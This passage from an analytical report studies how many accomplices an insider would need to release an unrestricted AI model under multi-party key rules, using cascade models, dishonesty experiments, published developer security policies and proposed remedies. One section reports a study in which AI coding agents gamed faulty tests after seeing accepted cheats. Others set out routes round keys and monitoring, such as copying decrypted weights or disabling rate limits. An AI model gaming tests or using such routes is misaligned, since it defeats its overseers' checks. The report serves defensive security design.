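| 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four who would never sign | 5 | 0 |
| 5 or more each | 1 | 4 |

The average keyholder's attitude predicts the outcome poorly. In the fifth row, the executive succeeds without any preparation even though half of the eight keyholders would never sign. The executive fails when acting alone in the third row, where everyone is fairly willing.

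Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the exact condition for everyone to join. At every level L, from 0 to one less than the group's size, more than L people must have a requirement of L or less. The process stops at the first level where this condition fails. Under a 5-of-9 rule, the usurper needs it to hold only for levels 0 to 4. In the second row of the table, the condition fails at level 1 because only the executive has a requirement of 1 or less.

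Macy and Evtushenko also simulated people who don't follow their requirements exactly. In groups of 100 with an average requirement of 25, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone when people were perfectly consistent. When people sometimes joined too early or too late, every group ended up joining, because a few early joiners filled the gaps. In groups of ten, the outcome remained very hard to predict. A designer with nine keyholders therefore can't rely on an estimate of how willing they are in general.

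The usurper may not need to recruit anyone if a keyholder approves by mistake or in haste. Suppose each of the eight keyholders in the second row has a 3% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is about 22%, and one is enough to start the cascade.

The number of corrupted keyholders must stay within the fault bound until the cascade ends. In the first row, an investigator who interviewed all nine keyholders the day before it began would have found one corrupted, well within the limit of four.

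The developer can weaken the process by keeping approvals hidden until a deadline, because keyholders who wait to see others sign would then see nothing. But they also couldn't check an executive's claim that four colleagues had already signed, so the developer should publish all the signatures at the deadline and release the model only some days later. The developer should, however, share the first objection immediately, because some keyholders may object only if somebody else does first.

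### How dishonesty spreads in experiments

Granovetter's model assumes that people respond to what others do, but his paper did not test this assumption. Experiments on dishonesty offer some evidence, though for much smaller offences than a seizure of power.

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) put volunteers in Germany into pairs. The first player rolled a die and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then rolled a die and did the same. Nobody could check either roll. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number of euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

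Pairs reported matches in 81.5% of rounds, compared with about 17% expected if they had been honest. People who played both parts themselves reported matches in 55% of rounds, so having a partner seems to have made people more dishonest.

In five of the 20 pairs, the first player reported a six every time. All five of their partners reported a match in every round, whereas only five of the other 15 second players did. Weisel and Shalvi ran the experiment again in Britain, with the original stakes and with doubled ones. There, five of the seven partners of players who always reported sixes claimed a match in every round, compared with seven of the other 33 second players. This looks like one person's blatant lying encouraging another's, but the numbers are small and the influence may run both ways, since a first player whose partner matches every report soon learns that it is safe to claim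 sixes.

Weisel and Shalvi also tried paying the second player €1 regardless of the outcome. Matches fell by about half, to 8.3 of the 20 rounds, but honest play would have produced only 3.3, so some people lied purely for their partner's benefit. A fixed fee for outside directors would probably help in a similar way, but they could still give in to a colleague's request.

Several well-known studies of dishonesty have been retracted or accused of using fabricated data, so replication matters. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* mentions that another group replicated the main result but found a smaller effect.

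*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 experimental conditions from 34 manuscripts, covering 10,923 people and 87,771 decisions. In repeated games, people lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as the game went on. But on average, groups went only about 36% of the way from honesty to the most profitable lie. They also lied less when their lies hurt third parties, which is encouraging because a power grab would hurt many people. A usurper would presumably try to hide that harm by presenting the release as a way to protect them.

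Leib and colleagues included only tasks with no punishment for lying, and most of the groups were pairs. Real keyholders could go to prison, and each considers eight colleagues rather than one partner. The experiments support the idea that one person's dishonesty makes another's more likely, but a designer can't use them to work out any keyholder's requirement.

In a separate article, Leib recommends that managers respond to even small deceptions before they spread, and forgive people who admit their own part in them. Forgiveness seems especially useful for keyholders, because someone who once signed a request without reading it may otherwise be afraid to refuse the next one, in case the usurper reveals the earlier lapse.

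### Cheating among AI agents

Researchers can measure this kind of influence much more precisely in AI agents than in people. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The results bear on designs that use AI agents as approvers, but they are not evidence of how human keyholders would behave.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. In one experiment, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions and see whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

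Vaid also varied how many accepted cheats the agents saw, which comes close to measuring Granovetter's requirements:

| Model | Cheated after seeing none | After seeing one | After seeing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most gpt-4.1 agents cheated after seeing one accepted cheat. About a third of the gpt-5.6-terra agents did not cheat even after seeing three. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The choice of model may therefore matter more than the number of agents on a panel.

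Cheating also spread when agents could see only some of the others. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Imitation only partly explains the cheating, because a teammate's cheat also showed the other agents how to pass the test. This may be why rejecting cheats gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Approving a release requires no technical trick, so the figures may not apply to a panel of AI approvers. Most of the experiments used a single model, and all used programming problems.

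Warnings worked much better when they arrived early. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, but 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted. In another experiment, the record did not label any submissions. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Members of a panel of AI approvers should therefore receive any objection before they learn that another member has approved.

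## Assessing an AI developer's approval rules

The developer in the running example is invented, so an analyst can know every detail of its rules. Real developers publish much less, partly because the details would help attackers. The rules they describe mostly require two people, so an insider who can act as one of them needs to recruit at most one other person.

### Two people at Anthropic

In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its security for the release of Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how employees get access to a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. They must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access expires automatically after a limited period.

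The rule was still in force in February 2026, when Anthropic listed it in a report on its models' risks and withheld part of the description for public safety. The latest publicly available version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In October Anthropic still planned to maintain or improve the protections introduced with Opus 4, though it said the specific methods might change.

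The two-party rule makes it harder for a thief who has hacked one employee's account to reach the weights, but it offers much less protection against employees themselves. Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it claims to stop, and defines them as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition includes the people who use the rule. Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, according to its policy's history (Anthropic, 2026).

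An employee who can request access and wants to misuse it needs one accomplice to approve the request, or none if a colleague believes a false reason for it. Anthropic does not say publicly whether employees can choose who approves their requests. If they can, any one of the possible approvers could be that accomplice.

The rule also covers only access to a model's weights, which people don't need in order to use the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. For about two weeks, they had access to models including Claude Mythos Preview, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90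 minutes. Nobody took any weights, so the two-party rule did not apply.

Anthropic has also set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without its cybersecurity safeguards. A count of the routes to a less restricted model must include these partners as well as contractors.

In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic recommends much stronger controls once AI can do the work of large research teams. It says developers should then restrict the ability of every insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", to break the rules on internal use. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it if other developers do not.

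Anthropic's own plan relies more on watching insiders. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. This should make it more likely that somebody notices a plot, but the plot would still need the same number of people. The monitoring also works only if the usurper doesn't control whoever receives the alerts.

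### Other developers, standards and proposals

Google DeepMind has published an aim rather than an approval rule. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting how many people can access model weights on their own. Staff would do their normal work through software interfaces, which the company could then secure. If this cut the number of people who can act alone from 200 to five, for example, there would be far fewer potential lone usurpers, but any of the remaining five could still act without recruiting anyone.

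The most demanding published requirements come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a first draft of what a developer needs to withstand the most capable states. The draft addresses attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force hopes to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029.

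The draft requires two authorised people for operations on the weights of protected models. At least one must be a *custodian*, someone who has passed the highest of five levels of vetting. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the areas that house the protected systems. A custodian who wants to misuse the weights needs to recruit only one other authorised person. An authorised person who isn't a custodian must recruit a custodian, and custodians undergo interviews, intensive monitoring and new checks every 13 months.

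Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies may be unable to vet people well enough without the government's help. They also repeat NIST's advice to consider rotating approvers to make collusion harder. But their two-person rule does not require the approvers to have different managers. They also let the developer enforce the rule with either a divided key or approval software, and whoever administers the software may be able to bypass both approvers.

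In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has brought the development of human-level AI into a single project. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have the final say on whether the project could train a new model or give a system wider permissions. The proposal's summary doesn't say how many members must agree, so it isn't enough to work out how many someone would have to recruit to control the board's decisions. That number would also depend on who appoints the members.

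Stopping the project would be easier than continuing it, because either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A usurper who wanted work to continue would have to control or mislead both groups. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends preparing a response to an internal power grab.

The board can refuse only what it is told about. One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for urgent warnings is CRITIC, a system that US agencies use for critical intelligence. According to a 1979 description, any official could write an alert, and the National Security Agency delivered it to every recipient at the same time. This makes it harder to tell different recipients different things. But only that agency could send alerts, so it could also block them.

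### A trial that needed two organisations

Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) have tried sharing approval between organisations. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the trial, which ran on software from the non-profit OpenMined.

The two organisations rehearsed a test in which the institute would keep its questions about biology secret and Anthropic would keep its model's weights secret. They used a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that hides its data even from the computer's operators and can prove which program it has run. The trial went roughly like this:

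1. The institute supplied the test code, which Anthropic could read.
2. Each organisation could approve or refuse every computation.
3. The model and the questions went into the enclave.
4. The enclave ran the code and issued certificates proving that it had run only what both sides had approved.

Once everything was loaded, the test took less than two hours. The organisations rehearsed with public questions and GPT-2, a small public model from 2019. Beers and Toner say that the largest models will require significant engineering work, but that the basic research problems are solved.

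This is a 2-of-2 rule, so either organisation can block a computation. A usurper at Anthropic who wanted to run a different computation in the enclave would need at least one recruit at the institute, unless the institute's staff approved it by mistake. That recruit would work for a different employer and answer to a government. Anthropic's rule for weights also requires two approvals, but both can come from people with the same manager.

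The institute's approval was necessary only inside the enclave. A company that keeps another copy of its model can run that copy elsewhere without approval. Outside approval would be necessary for every use only if the company destroyed or locked every other copy. The outside body could then stop all the company's work with the model, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

### Outsiders who can look but not refuse

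Developers gave outside evaluators much more access in 2026, but mostly to observe. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its roadmap describes embedded evaluators as independent, with deeper access than usual, but doesn't mention any power to block a model's training or release.

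Earlier in 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* argued that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Public criticism like this can embarrass a company or alert a regulator, but a usurper doesn't need METR's approval to act.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the closest thing to an outside veto. The trust helps choose the company's board and has no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, it can now request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers. This power allows the trust to reject a reviewer but not a model.

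Evaluators without a vote don't change the number of people a usurper must recruit, but they add people who might report a plot. If each has a 0.2 probability of reporting, as assumed earlier, six evaluators would all stay silent 26% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the six share an employer and the usurper may be able to hide the same evidence from all of them.

### What a key can enforce

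A key protects an action only if nobody can carry out that action without it. After five of the nine keyholders approve a release, the release machine decrypts the model's files and a server loads the weights into the memory of its AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues note that data there is unencrypted during computation. An administrator may then be able to copy the weights from the server without using the key again, and operators can likewise give the model tasks that the keyholders never approved.

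| What the developer wants to control | What a key can do | Who can still get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the stored model | Prevent it, if every copy is encrypted | Anyone with an unencrypted copy or a backup of the key |
| Running only an approved program | Prevent other programs, if the hardware refuses unsigned code | People who control the hardware or its settings |
| Using a running model only for its approved purpose | Nothing | Operators, and anyone who can turn off monitoring |
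| Keeping an ordinary model's refusals in place | Nothing, unless the ordinary model is locked too | Researchers who can fine-tune it |
| Shutting a model down | Authorise the order | People who can make the machines ignore it |

Chips that support *confidential computing* would help, because they can shield their memory from the server's administrator and receive the decryption key only after proving which program they are running. The keyholders could then approve a particular program without having to trust the administrator. But commercial chips do not yet provide full protection. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the server's main processor, and that manufacturers do not claim to stop physical attacks. An insider could also extract data by combining individually authorised operations.

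For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what work on AI security mattered most. The group ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. A developer that relies on either today is using technology that specialists consider unfinished.

Anthropic also slows theft of its model weights, which take up several terabytes, by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying two terabytes would take a little over two days, which might be long enough for somebody to notice. The limit doesn't affect a usurper who runs the model without copying it. Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. It could reveal that somebody had replaced an approved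 model, but only after the replacement had produced output.

All these controls depend on people who can change or disable them. An administrator who can turn off the speed limit alone should be counted along with the keyholders, even if that administrator holds no key.

### The assessment, step by step

An analyst can combine the methods from the earlier sections in this order:

1. Name the action by its result, and say who the usurper is. Release and shutdown need separate assessments.
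2. List the routes to that result, including those that don't need a key. Contractors, outside partners, emergency procedures and the people who maintain the controls are easy to forget.
3. For each route, find the group that needs the fewest recruits.
4. Merge keyholders who share a common cause. If one manager, employer, supplier or belief could win over several people, treat them as one member with several keys and count again.
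5. Ask what each remaining person would gain by joining and risk by refusing or informing. This doesn't change the count, but it shows how hard the recruits would be to find and keep.
6. Ask how the number of corrupted people could change through new appointments, long terms, repeated requests or approvals that others can see.
7. Report a range, with the assumption behind each end of it.

The usurper can win over all three engineers with one instruction, so the analyst should report both the number of recruits and the number of separate approaches the usurper has to make.

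The table applies these steps to the release rule, with the executive who manages the engineers as the usurper.

| What the analyst takes into account | Finding | Recruits needed |
|---|---|---|
| The rule on paper | Any 5 of 9 can release the model, and the executive holds one key | 4 |
| Every route, if the engineers judge for themselves | One engineer can help reissue keys, or one researcher can remove an ordinary model's refusals | 1 |
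| Every route, if the engineers obey without knowing the purpose | An engineer reissues four "lost" keys in good faith | 0 |
| The vote alone, if the engineers judge for themselves | The developer has closed all the other routes | 4 |
| The vote alone, if the engineers obey without knowing the purpose | The executive needs one more approval | 1 |
| The vote alone, if the directors also sign without knowing the purpose | The executive controls six keys | 0 |
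| What recruits might gain or risk | Four average colleagues all stay silent 41% of the time, and four close friends 92% | 4 |
| How the number could change | Keyholders who see others sign may follow one by one | 4, perhaps with none approached in advance |

The developer could report that the executive needs no recruits today if the engineers approve whatever they are told is routine, and one if they don't. Closing the other routes would raise this range to between one and four, provided the executive doesn't also control the directors. Reporting an average, such as "about two", would hide the most useful information, which is that the safeguard depends mainly on whether three engineers ask questions.

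Blocking a shutdown takes a different number of recruits. The suggested rule lets any two of the nine shut the model down, so an executive who wants to keep it running needs seven recruits, or four if the executive can make the engineers unreachable. But if an administrator can make the machines ignore the order, one recruit might be enough.

### Comparing the remedies

Earlier sections discussed five remedies: a higher threshold, outside keyholders, separate groups, random selection and a delay. The table compares them with the present rule of any 5 of 9, assuming that the developer has already closed every route except the vote. In the outside-keyholder case, the developer gives two of the engineers' keys to people outside the company, leaving four insiders and five outsiders with keys.

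| Remedy | Recruits added | Blocking power given away | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 7 of 9 | 2 | Three people can block, instead of five | Two more approvals to collect |
| Move two engineers' keys to outsiders | 0 if the engineers judge for themselves, 2 if they obey | Still five people, but the outsiders can now block without an insider | Outsiders take longer to brief and reach |
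| Require 3 insiders and 2 outsiders | 0 if the engineers judge for themselves, 1 if they obey | Two people can block, instead of five | Every release waits for two of the three outsiders |
| Draw the nine secretly from 100 people | 15 for an outside usurper, who then has a 1.5% chance per draw | Still five of the nine, but the usurper can't choose which five | A new group to brief for each request |
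| Wait three days after the fifth approval | 0 | None, unless somebody can cancel the release | Three days |

Moving two keys outside the company is a good tradeoff. If the engineers obey the executive, the executive must recruit three people instead of one, the same as under 7 of 9, and blocking still takes five people. The four remaining insiders also can't release the model by themselves, even if the company is near bankruptcy and they are all desperate. But this works only if the executive doesn't choose the new keyholders.

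Requiring two outsiders is stronger when the executive controls every insider, because the executive must then recruit two people. One recruit is enough under 7 of 9 or after moving two keys, and the present rule requires none. A developer that requires two outsiders should probably appoint more than three, so that illness and holidays don't block legitimate work. With five, four would have to refuse or be absent to block a request.

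Random selection raises the number of recruits most, but a company with only 12 people who understand the decision can't use it effectively.

The delay doesn't increase the number of people a plotter must recruit, but it may be the most useful remedy against deception. An engineer who signed what she thought was a routine test has three days to read the published order and realise what she approved. People who joined the plot knowingly also have more time to change their minds. If each of four recruits has a 5% chance of reporting the plot on any given day, independently of the others, the chance that all four stay silent for three days is 54%.

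The developer must also decide who can cancel a release during the delay. If any one keyholder can, every keyholder has a veto. If cancelling takes as many people as approving, a warning may come too late. A reasonable compromise is to let any two keyholders suspend the release for a week while the full group reviews it. Shutdowns should not have the same delay, which would be dangerous because they have to take effect immediately.

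The developer should first close the other routes, because these remedies change only the vote. It should then add the delay and move the two keys. A higher threshold or a separate-groups rule is worth the loss of blocking power only if the developer has reason to think the executive controls more than the engineers.

### Signs that a count is too high

An analyst who has read only the voting rule will usually report one less than the threshold, so an insider under a 5-of-9 rule would need four accomplices. That figure may be right, but it is suspect if it comes without a list of the routes a usurper could take, or if it is the same for every possible usurper, since an executive, an engineer and an outsider rarely have the same powers.

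Another sign is a count that rises whenever the company appoints a keyholder, no matter who that person works for. Suppose the company gives keys to two more engineers on the executive's team, making five, and raises the threshold from five to seven. On paper, the number of people the executive must recruit rises from four to six. But if all five engineers obey without asking questions, the executive still needs only one recruit from outside the team.

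A list of exceptions can also reveal missing routes. In May 2025, Anthropic said that it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls, which any large company will have. For each one, the analyst should ask who can use it and whether anyone else has to agree.

Approval records provide more direct evidence. If keyholders have approved hundreds of requests, each within a minute, and never refused one, they may be signing without reading. Anthropic reported a similar problem among staff who use Claude Code, its AI programming tool, which usually asks a person before running an unfamiliar command. Their review appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Anthropic thought people probably stop being careful because almost every command is harmless. Keyholders who make a few important decisions a year may pay more attention, but a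 developer shouldn't assume they will.

A developer can test its approvers with false requests. Suppose that 30% of approvers sign a plausible request with a made-up reason. If a two-person rule lets the requester ask each of ten approvers in turn, the chance that at least one will sign is 97%, assuming they decide independently. A usurper would almost certainly not need to recruit anyone, although the rule appears to require one accomplice. If the system instead assigns one approver at random and doesn't allow a second attempt, the chance of getting a signature falls to 30%.

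A developer can also test the whole recruit count by asking a trusted team to obtain a harmless stand-in for the unrestricted model, using any means available to real staff, and recording who helped and what they knew. If the team's only helper is an engineer who thought she was replacing a lost key, the recruit count is zero because she didn't knowingly take part, even if the analyst had calculated four.
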